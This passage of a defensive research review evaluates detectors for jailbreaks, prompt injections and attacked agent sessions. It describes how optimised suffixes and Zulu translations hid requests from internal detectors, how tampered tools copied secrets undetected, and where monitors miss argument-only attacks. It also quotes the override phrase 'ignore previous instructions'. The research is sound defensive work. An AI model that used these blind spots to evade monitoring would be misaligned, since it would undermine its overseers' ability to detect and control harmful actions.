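The improvement came mainly from adding up evidence, and using entropy contributed little. On Llama-2-7B, a running sum of entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, while a running sum of each token's surprise (the last column of the five-token table) had an AUROC of 0.92. Using only the highest value in the prompt gave 0.71 for entropy and 0.78 for surprise. Adding up evidence improves port-scan detection in the same way.

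The running sum raised too many false alarms to work as an alarm by itself. On Llama-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1 (0.82), about 20% of the flagged prompts were harmless. Since half of the test prompts were attacks, these figures imply that the detector flagged roughly one in five harmless prompts.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tried the running sum as a first filter for LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, the filter avoided 42% of the calls to one version of LLaMA Guard and 34% of the calls to another, without reducing F1. This saves time because LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt, while the running sum uses probabilities that the main model has already computed. However, all their attacks consisted of a request followed by an optimised suffix, so the results don't show how the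 filter would perform on the role-play prompts in the audit, which have no such suffix.

### Thresholds that fail on real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, compared windowed perplexity with four detectors that monitor a model's internal activity:

- MTK is the layer-by-layer detector by Zhang and colleagues from the previous section.
- GradSafe compares how the model's parameters would change in response to a prompt with the changes that known safe and unsafe prompts produce.
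- HiddenDetect measures internal signals related to refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal representations of harmless and harmful prompts.

The tests used four open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and twelve families of jailbreak, including optimised suffixes, translations into Zulu, persuasive paraphrases and requests broken into parts.

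The researchers first set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The second column of the table shows how many harmless ToxicChat prompts each detector flagged. For the other columns, they set the thresholds using real users' prompts instead. Each range covers the four models, and the detection rates are averages over the twelve families.

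| Detector | False alarms with the 5% Dolly threshold | AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% budget | Attacks caught, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 0.91–0.96 | 55–74% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 0.79–0.95 | 35–70% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 0.59–0.93 | 9–53% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 0.88–0.95 | 40–71% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 0.52–0.60 | 12–25% | 8.5–17.1% |

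MTK flagged two to five times as many harmless prompts as its threshold was supposed to allow. The small calibration sample of 200 prompts probably doesn't explain the excess. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone should rarely push the rate above about 9%, and calibrating MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts produced fewer false alarms. More likely, the Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low for real use. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model also exceeded 5%. Thresholds carried over better between the two real collections than from Dolly to either one.

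A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. On Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, but it flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. After recalibration, it flagged 5.4% of those prompts and caught 57% of attacks.

With a false-alarm budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 0.4% of the best detector's alarms would be real attacks. The models tested were small and older, and the researchers had to adapt GradSafe themselves for models other than Llama-2, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. The study also counted attack prompts whether or not they led to harm. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful help that someone could act on.

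Windowed perplexity had the lowest AUROC on three of the four models, close to guessing on average. But at the 1% budget it caught every prompt in one suffix-based family, SAA, on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. SAA accounts for between half and two-thirds of its average detection rate on those models, and on Llama-2 it lifted that rate above MTK's, at 17.1% against 12.5%. This success is narrow because the 500 SAA prompts all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes.

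The same kind of suffix hid requests from MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK on 850 different harmful requests with and without SAA suffixes. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the requests with the suffix and 94% without it. On Llama-3, it caught 0.7% with the suffix and 97% without it. An attacker who adds such a suffix to evade the internal detector produces text that a perplexity filter can catch, which is a good reason to run both.

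### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on SAA prompts for Llama-2, but it caught only 11.4% of them at the 5% budget. Both figures can be right because AUROC does not depend on a single threshold.

Suppose a detector scores 100 harmless prompts, and every attack scores above 94 of them and below the other six, giving an AUROC of 0.94. A defender who can accept only five false alarms has to set the threshold above the sixth-highest harmless score, so the detector catches no attacks. Accepting one more false alarm lets the defender lower the threshold below all the attacks, and the detector catches every one.

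The actual results for SAA on Llama-2 were nearly as abrupt. Detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in setting the threshold would therefore determine whether the detector caught about a tenth of these attacks or all of them. On Llama-3 the failure was more stable, with a detection rate of 0.2% despite an AUROC of 0.918.

Other detectors had the same problem. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. Without SAA, nine still did, mostly because of the Zulu prompts. The few harmless prompts with the highest scores set the threshold, so a detector's usefulness depends much more on them than on the ordinary prompts that make up most of the AUROC calculation.

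### What the reference data changed

MTK compares each prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. Its last step flags prompts that depart from the pattern of harmless ones, as an anomaly detector does, but its measurements depend on which known harmful prompts are in the bank. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new banks from the same sources and kept everything else fixed, detection of the same SAA prompts on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also repeated the full published procedure with about 50 random seeds. The seeds in MTK's public release ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. The researchers drew no conclusion about why, but testing only the released seeds would overstate the performance a defender should expect.

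They then replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which were in the test set. The next table gives detection rates at the 5% budget.

| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other 11 families, before | Other 11 families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |
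| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful ones did not improve detection of SAA on any model, so the gains came from the specific examples. On three models, MTK behaved rather like a signature detector, catching a kind of attack once it had examples of that kind. This supports the prediction that detectors will catch variants of known attacks better than new ones. However, the new examples also lowered detection of other attacks on every model, and of SAA itself on Mistral, whereas adding a signature does not normally stop the old ones from working.

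Some of MTK's performance also came from a quirk in the data, as in the DARPA evaluation. Three harmful reference prompts in the Llama-2 bank contained formatting errors that happened to place them close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws, MTK ranked SAA attacks better when the bank contained more of these errors.

### Perplexity and writing style in injected documents

To detect a prompt injection, a detector must find a malicious passage in a document that may otherwise be harmless. Perplexity helps little because it varies so widely among ordinary documents. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared clean documents with ones that an attacker had planted to spoil a system's answers. In one collection, the clean documents had a mean perplexity of 29 (standard deviation 101), and perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.548. In a collection of financial texts, the planted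 documents were more fluent than the clean ones. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that injected documents had higher perplexity than clean ones on average, but that attackers could lower it to the normal range.

Another way to measure form is by writing style. One of Munirathinam's detectors looks for an abrupt change of style within a document, which might indicate that someone else wrote part of it. It had a perfect F1 on an artificial test set he created along with it. In a test on 50 new business documents, it caught none of the 30 that contained paraphrased injections.

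*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) surveyed more than 1.2 billion web pages by searching for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". It rejected perplexity and learned detectors as too computationally intensive at that scale. Signatures are still the practical choice for a first search of that size, although the survey would have missed injections worded differently.

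### False alarms on harmless instructions

Most current injection detectors are classifiers trained on examples of injected and harmless text. They read the whole text, so in principle they can use its meaning. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) was co-written by David Wagner, who also co-wrote the 2002 study of mimicry attacks. It applied Axelsson's base-rate argument to these classifiers and set a strict limit of 0.1% false positives. At that limit, its detector caught 65.3% of injections, compared with 9.4% for Meta's PromptGuard, the best earlier detector tested. If one text in 10,000 contained an injection, the detector's precision would be about 6%, which is still low but much higher than that of the jailbreak detectors above.

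However, Jacob and colleagues had trained the detector on part of the same benchmark, and such results may not carry over to other text. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) found that trained detectors flagged at most 0.22% of clean documents from the collection they were trained on, but false alarms were a severe problem on clean documents from a different collection.

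Harmless instructions are especially likely to cause false alarms. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar tool. The tool may respond with "simplify complex sentences", which is an instruction, but one the user wanted. A detector that treats every instruction in a tool's response as an attack will flag it.

Tests confirm that some detectors flag harmless prompts that contain words common in injections, such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of such prompts, and none of the four older open detectors it tested correctly passed more than 60% of them. Newer models do better on this set. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other models flagged none. Those two are general safety models, though, and a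 model that rarely flags injections will also rarely flag harmless prompts that resemble them.

In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a combination of defences gave false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of the texts that set off false alarms contained language that resembled instructions, as technical documentation often does.

The best detector in *PIDS-Bench* had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of the benchmark's 872 harmless prompts, which come from public collections and mention subjects such as security or system prompts. It flagged 59% of the prompts phrased like instructions, such as requests to act as a character, and 25% of the rest. With F1 held at 0.95 or more, the detector still flagged at least 23% of the 872 prompts on average. It gave most of its false alarms a score close to certainty, so raising the threshold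 a little would not remove them.

Adding training examples reduced false alarms only on similar text. After *PIDS-Bench* added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data, the false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on other prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. A simple keyword detector caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test data and flagged 23% of the harmless prompts about security.

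### Detectors inside an agent

The input to an agent's detector is mostly tool responses, such as database records, calendar entries and confirmations. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen injection detectors on such responses. He replayed the tool calls that correctly solve each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model or any attack, so every response was certain to be harmless. For the attacks, he planted published injections and marked each response that differed from the clean version. A third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts injections into emails, tables and answers about code.

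The table shows six of the detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless responses. The last three columns give the share of injections caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo responses flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
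| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The fifteen detectors' false-positive rates at the default threshold ranged from zero to 93%. PIGuard, for example, gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually raised many on the other. False alarms add up over a task, because an AgentDojo task involves three or four tool responses on average and a single flag can stop the task.

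The detection rates were much less consistent. The rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one did not predict its rank on the other. PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete examples from that benchmark. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool responses. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool responses with an instruction from its training data and 56% of those with an unfamiliar one, so training on an instruction did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was new.

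Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the relevant training sets and found no copies of his test attacks. The detector's results are the most encouraging in this section, but the test sets are too small to show whether it meets Axelsson's standard. It raised no false alarms on 339 responses, but its true false-alarm rate could still be close to 1%. Both benchmarks are also simulations, and real web pages and files are messier.

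The format of the data strongly affected false positives, even though these classifiers read the whole text. When Liu stripped the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and labeling the text a tool result instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 86% to 4.4%. Neither change altered the meaning of the data, so both detectors were responding partly to how it was presented.

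Liu also asked two general language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whether a tool's response was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At the same 1% rate, they caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than Horizon-Labs did. Comparing a response with the user's request should help with cases like the grammar tool, but the result depends on what the models are asked. Liu asked about unwanted actions, and on BIPIA one of the two models caught more than 60% of the injections involving malicious code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question.

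## Controlled tests on agent behaviour

A defender who misses an injected instruction may still detect what the agent does next. Two studies from 2026 tested this on recorded agent sessions. Zavrak found that measurements of form did only a little better than guessing. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues found that counts of system calls could detect kinds of attack missing from the training data. These results can both be right, because the two sets of attacks differed in whether they left anything for a detector to count.

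### Tool calls with and without their content

Zavrak studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. His main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or querying a database. Eight language models carried out the tasks normally, producing 605 harmless sessions. The 3,797 attacked sessions all came from one model. The attacks changed the arguments of tool calls, the tools' responses or, in about 82% of these sessions, both.

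He gave the same kind of classifier two descriptions of each session. One was metadata, which consisted of each tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. The other was content, represented by sentence embeddings of the arguments and responses. The classifier, a neural network called GraphSAGE, treats a session as a graph, with links between consecutive tool calls and between calls that pass data to each other. He trained it on sessions from some tasks and tested it on sessions from others.

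The classifier's AUROC was 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. Using content, it caught 77% of attacked sessions and flagged 11% of harmless ones. The metadata score varied across three runs (a standard deviation of 0.106), so its exact value is unreliable, but the gap between the two scores is much larger than that variation. Metadata can work better than this: the detector by Abbasi and colleagues discussed earlier used similar measurements and scored 0.879 on other sessions.

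The choice of model mattered less than the choice of features. A network that ignored the links between calls scored 0.896 on content, and logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, matched GraphSAGE's 0.917. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best at 0.975. This fits the mathematical limit described earlier, since a better model cannot recover information that the measurements left out.

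However, the content scores may be too high because every attacked session came from one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight. A classifier could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify the model, but had too few harmless sessions from it to rule out the same problem with embeddings. Results were weaker on a second dataset, ATBench, whose sessions typically have only two or three tool calls and whose attacks are subtler. The best classifier there had an AUROC of 0.784, and GraphSAGE caught 64% of attacks while flagging 26% of harmless sessions.

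### How shared tasks inflate a score

Splitting agent sessions at random into training and test sets can inflate scores, as Campos found for network records. RAS-Eval has about 55 sessions per task, so a random split puts sessions from nearly every task in both sets, and a classifier can then score well by recognising the task.

In an invented example, a calendar task has 90 attacked sessions and 10 harmless ones, and a file task has 10 attacked sessions and 90 harmless ones. A classifier gives every session that uses calendar tools a high score and every other session a low one. If we pick one attacked and one harmless session at random, the attacked one scores higher 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and they tie 18% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90, even though the classifier measures nothing about the attacks. It would do no better than guessing on a third task with different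 tools.

Zavrak measured the effect by dividing the same sessions both ways.

| Features | AUROC, tasks kept separate | AUROC, random division | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

The content scores in this table come from a different graph network, GAT, which did slightly worse than GraphSAGE. The paper lists the metadata score of 0.640 under GraphSAGE in one comparison and under GAT in another, but the gap between the metadata and content scores is at least 0.25 either way.

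With a random split, metadata scored 0.898, slightly higher than content scored on unfamiliar tasks. A researcher who used only the random split would have concluded that tool names and response lengths were good enough. The metadata score rose more than the content score because tool names are a direct clue to the task. Hashes may add to the problem, since identical arguments produce identical hashes and a classifier can memorise the values that appeared in attacks.

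### Why changed arguments were hard to detect

Even with content features, the detector missed most attacks that changed only the arguments. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 86.9% of the 527 attacks that changed both arguments and responses, 81.8% of the 77 that changed only responses, and 21 of the 57 (36.8%) that changed only arguments. With only 57 sessions in the last group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%, which is still far below the other two.

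Zavrak attributes the difference to the size of the change. An attacker who replaces one file path or document number with another changes a few characters in a longer argument, so the embedding moves only slightly, and harmless sessions differ from each other by as much. If the attack also falsifies the response, the detector has a second chance to detect it.

The detector's inputs also leave out the user's request. Suppose an agent opens "budget-2025.xlsx". That is correct if the user asked for the 2025 budget, but it may be an attack or a mistake if they asked for the 2026 one. The tool, argument and response are the same in both cases, so a detector has to compare the call with the request to tell them apart. A better embedding of the call alone would not help.

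### Counting an agent's effects on the computer

King and colleagues made two records of each of 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running agents. The application record contained the user's prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the agent's transcript. The system-call record covered 15 kinds of call and averaged about 3,500 events per session. Each session ran in its own container, an isolated environment on the computer, so the researchers could tell which session had made each call.

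The attacks included tampered versions of real tools, harmful requests from the user, and instructions hidden in files, web pages or the agent's saved memory. The researchers sorted the attacks into 12 types and the types into seven families.

They then reduced each session to 86 numbers. Of these, 57 came from system calls, such as how many programs the session started, how many outside addresses it contacted and how much it wrote compared with how much it read. The other 29 came from the application record, such as the number of tool calls and the length of the tool descriptions. A few of the 29 count patterns of wording, such as phrases that sound like commands, but the rest are plainly shape features, such as how many files a session opened but not which ones.

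King and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar attacks by removing one attack family from the training data, testing on that family, and repeating this for all seven. They also held back the harmless sessions that used the same tools as the removed attacks, which guards against the inflation described above. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Application record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
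| Boosted trees, familiar attack families | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| Boosted trees, unseen families | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| Falco's standard rules, unseen families | – | 0.572 | – |
| Model of harmless call sequences, unseen families | – | 0.517 | – |

Boosted trees did clearly better than chance on attack families that were not in their training data, and better still with both records. But they did much worse on these families than on those they were trained on, as the history of intrusion detection would predict.

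Falco is a widely used open-source program that checks system calls against a list of rules. At its normal setting, it flagged every session, harmless or not. The 0.572 figure comes from counting how many different rules each session broke. Falco's standard rules suit servers, where starting a command shell or creating a hidden file is unusual, but Claude Code does both in ordinary work. Rules written for agents might therefore do better.

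The method in the last row is the closest to the system-call method of Forrest and colleagues. A neural network trained only on harmless sessions learned to predict the next system call, and the detector flagged sessions with many calls the network had rated unlikely. It did no better than guessing. King and colleagues think this is because agent sessions are short and varied, unlike the long-running server programs that such methods were developed for. Two other models that ignored the order of the calls did at least as well as one that preserved it. The boosted trees learned from labelled examples of the other six attack families, so their score of 0.750 does not show that a detector trained only on normal activity would work.

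The counts distinguished attacks from harmless sessions mainly at the extremes. The median attack and the median harmless session both started seven programs, but the top 1% of harmless sessions started at least 63 and the top 1% of attacks at least 23,453. Network connections followed a similar pattern, with medians of 29 and 31, but the top 1% of harmless sessions made at least 259 connections and the top 1% of attacks at least 93,907. Some of these attacks were designed to use up the computer's resources, so the activity being counted was itself the harm, as in a network flood.

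A language model trained on summaries of the system calls did better than the boosted trees, with an AUROC of 0.922 on unseen families. The summaries listed network addresses and the names of temporary files, which are not among the 86 numbers. When King and colleagues hid most of these details and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759, about the same as the boosted trees got from counts. Knowing where data goes is useful in practice, but probably less so than this experiment suggests. For safety, the attacks sent data to addresses reserved for documentation and testing, which real attackers would not use, and the model may have learned to recognise them.

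### Why the two results differ

The usefulness of each record depended on the type of attack. The next table gives the average AUROC of ten detectors for five of the 12 types, after the detectors had trained on attacks of the same type.

| Attack | Number of attacks | Application record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying secrets into logs | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Corrupting audit logs | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
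| Using up resources | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Planting instructions in reference documents | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first type, a tampered tool does what the agent asked but also reads a secret, such as a password, and writes it to a log. The transcript contains only the normal response. Six of the ten detectors were language models that read the transcript, so they could not detect the theft. Counting system calls was more useful in this case than reading the text, because the calls include the additional reading and writing.

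Planted instructions in reference documents showed the opposite pattern, with system calls giving a weaker signal than the application record. The attack works by changing the text the agent reads or writes, and the computer handles altered text like any other text. Wagner and Soto's imagined mail program, which changed "is" to "isn't", would escape notice for the same reason.

Most of the attacks in Zavrak's main dataset also work by altering text. More than nine in ten falsified a response, and the rest changed only the arguments. King and colleagues list false tool responses among three kinds of manipulation that leave no identifiable trace in either of their records, and did not count them as attacks to detect. The studies' results are also closer than the headline figures suggest. On unseen families, boosted trees scored 0.703 from the application counts alone, not far above the 0.640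 obtained from metadata on new tasks. The better results came from also recording the computer's activity.

King and colleagues' labelling method may favour system calls. They counted a session as an attack only if the records contained evidence that the attack had taken effect. For 70 of the 141 attack designs, this evidence consisted entirely of system calls, such as opening a password file and then sending data. They also excluded 396 sessions in which the agent used the malicious material but the expected evidence didn't appear. They tested for bias by considering only the 239 attacks with identifying evidence in the application record. System calls still gave higher scores in most comparisons, but lower ones for boosted trees on familiar attack families.

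Shape features therefore work when an attack has to leave side effects that the defender records, but not when it changes only the meaning of an argument or a response. Before choosing a detector, a defender can list the harms that matter most and check whether each would change anything the system counts. Password theft usually would, because a program has to read the password and store or send it, but a false medical result or a payment to the wrong account might not.

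### A count that did not carry over

Every session in the main experiment used Claude Code. To find out whether the detectors had learned patterns specific to that program, King and colleagues recorded 592 sessions of another language model, Devstral 2, in their own small agent program. They trained each detector on one attack family from the original sessions and tested it on the same family in the new ones.

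Boosted trees had an average AUROC of 0.842 on the new sessions. TabPFN, a neural network built for tables of numbers, scored only 0.662. It ranked almost every attack of one kind correctly but scored below 0.5 on two other families, so it tended to rank harmless sessions above those attacks.

The researchers shuffled the values of each of the 86 features in turn and measured how much the results changed. They traced much of the problem to one feature, the number of distinct files in the computer's temporary directory. Claude Code writes its own temporary files, so the count was never zero in the original sessions. The new program keeps its intermediate results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. TabPFN had no earlier examples with a count of zero and treated it as strong evidence, whereas the boosted trees could work largely without the feature.

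This weakness of shape features is unrelated to attackers. The count depended as much on how an engineer had designed the program as on what the agent was doing. Sentence embeddings can also depend on how a program works, but changing where it keeps temporary files would not change the meaning of its tool calls. The size of the drop is uncertain because the averages cover only five families, and results varied widely among them. Still, a company that changes its agent software should retest its detector on harmless sessions before relying on the old threshold.

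### What the scores mean in use

Both studies used staged attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors. King and colleagues also redirected all network traffic to their own server, which accepted every connection. On a real network, some connections would fail, which would change the counts.

An AUROC also does not give a detector's precision, which depends on how common attacks are. The boosted trees that scored 0.975 on Zavrak's data caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. About 86% of the sessions in that dataset were attacks, so nearly 99% of alerts would be correct. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of alerts would be correct.

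For tampered tools, King and colleagues' boosted trees with both records caught 86% of attacks while flagging 0.9% of other sessions. At one attack per 1,000 sessions, about 9% of their alerts would be real. That is good compared with the other detectors in this report, and a slower second check could reduce the false alarms. But the attacks came from familiar families, and the researchers set the threshold on the test sessions, so a defender should expect worse results.

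Qwen3-80B, a language model that had not been trained on the data, caught 73% of the same attacks at a false-positive rate of 7.3%. When the false-positive rate was limited to 5%, it caught 0.7%. The model gave many sessions the same score, so no threshold could separate the attacks from the harmless sessions tied with them. Language models used as judges may need finer scores before defenders can use them with a strict limit on false alarms.

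Signature detection did worse on this test. Cisco's scanner checks tool descriptions for known suspicious phrases before the agent runs. It caught 15.9% of the attacks and flagged 16.3% of the other sessions. Some malicious descriptions used new wording, and 52 of the 82 tampered tools had altered code but unchanged descriptions.

### Learning what normal sessions look like

Three other detectors learn more about the expected course of a session, but they need different training data. *TraceAegis* comes closest to classical anomaly detection because it builds its rules from harmless sessions. It first learns the order in which an agent uses its tools. In a test with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, the agent had to use the tools that record and analyse symptoms before the tool for any department. A language model then summarises the conditions for each step, for example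 that knee pain leads to orthopaedics.

A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows the normal order but breaks the learned condition. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, *TraceAegis* caught 148 of 150 such anomalies. DeepSeek-V3 caught 113 without the learned rules. In a security exercise at a technology company, *TraceAegis* found 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the path taken by an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished testing the code. These results are encouraging for an agent with a narrow job, which has few normal paths.

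*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tuned a language model on labelled examples of good and bad sessions. The anomalies are procedural errors, such as a wrong tool argument, a pointless loop or a failure to stop after finishing the task. These errors are not attacks, so the results don't show how many hijacked agents the model would detect.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a neural network to match tasks with suitable plans and to reconstruct normal sequences of steps from a compressed form. The system treats a plan as an anomaly if it doesn't suit the task or if the network reconstructs it badly. The network works on sentence embeddings, so it uses the content of the steps as well as their order. It reached an F1 of 0.92. Standard anomaly detectors that averaged the embeddings of all steps reached at most 0.69, because one bad step has little effect on an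 average.

| Detector | Training data | False alerts in tests |
|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis* | Harmless sessions from the same agent | 1% to 28% of alerts, depending on the language model and task |
| *TrajAD* | About 57,000 labelled sessions, half with planted errors | 17% of alerts |
| *Trajectory Guard* | 5,752 good sessions, plus planted anomalies for setting the threshold | 6% of alerts |

About half the sessions in each of these tests were anomalous, so false alerts would make up a much larger share of all alerts in ordinary use. Advani also tested the detector on the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval, and it caught 86% of them. That test included no harmless sessions, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. The network had been trained on sessions from other sources, so it might have flagged many harmless RAS-Eval sessions too, because their format was unfamiliar.

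Even a detector that found every anomaly would face Denning's problem that abnormal activity is not always malicious. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 31,135 successful agent runs and found that 9.3% contained a procedural anomaly, such as ignoring an error message or changing a file before resolving an ambiguity. None of these runs was an attack. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and 9.3% of the rest contained anomalies, a perfect anomaly detector would flag about 93 non-malicious runs for each attack.

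## Studies of how detectors age

The tests of prompts and agents described so far measured detectors at one point in time, but a deployed detector has to handle activity that changes after its training ends. Researchers use the term concept drift for any change over time that makes a trained detector less accurate.

Such changes can come from attackers, users or the system's operator. Attackers invent new attacks, which the detector is likely to miss, and users find new uses for the system, which the detector may flag. The operator can replace the model or give an agent new tools, which may alter both attacks and normal activity. Most of the research concerns new attacks.

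### Testing in time order

The clearest measurements come from malware research, which has large collections of dated examples. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested published malware classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Researchers usually shuffle such a collection before splitting it into training and test sets, which puts closely related samples in both, as with Campos's network records. Shuffling also lets a classifier learn from 2016 apps before it is tested on 2014 apps.

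The table gives F1 for two classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Drebin checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, while MaMaDroid models the calls between an app's functions.

| Division of the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

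Over the two test years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps, about half of the total, and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. A neural network using the same features aged more slowly, with a score of 0.64, but also fell far short of its shuffled result.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test. All training examples must be older than all test examples. Malicious and harmless examples must come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can separate them by date, for instance by using the presence of functions that Android added later. The test set must contain a realistic share of malicious examples.

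A little human labelling slowed the decline considerably. Each month, the researchers added the correct labels for the 1% of new apps about which the classifier was least certain, then retrained it. This came to 709 apps in two years, or about one a day, and raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 72,000 or so apps would have raised it only to 0.82. However, the extended *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

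### Warning that a model is out of date

A defender also needs to know when a detector has started to fail, preferably before anyone has labelled the new attacks. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that sets aside predictions the classifier has no good basis for making. The method measures how much a new app differs from past examples, then calculates what share of the past examples in the predicted class were at least as unusual.

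Suppose the classifier labels an app harmless, but only 4 of 1,000 known harmless apps, or 0.4%, are at least as far from the typical harmless app as this one is. If the threshold is 1%, the system quarantines the app for a person to examine, however confident the classifier is. A rise in the number of quarantined apps is a sign that the classifier is out of date.

Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years. Without quarantine, its monthly F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on the setup. With each of three versions of the method, F1 on the apps left out of quarantine averaged between 0.76 and 0.95. Two of the versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years, which the researchers describe as doubling the model's lifespan. Using the classifier's own probabilities to decide what to quarantine gave little or no improvement, because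 an outdated classifier can assign high probabilities to wrong labels.

As the classifier declined, a growing share of the malware went into quarantine, while the share of harmless apps quarantined stayed fairly stable. Most of the decline therefore came from new attacks rather than new normal activity. This may not hold for chatbots, because users change their requests more freely than developers change their apps.

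The method also requires a lot of labeling. It quarantined about 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 that an average company can label by one estimate, but the sample contained only about 140 apps a day. A chatbot provider that quarantined the same share of a million daily prompts would have nearly 200,000 to examine each day.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

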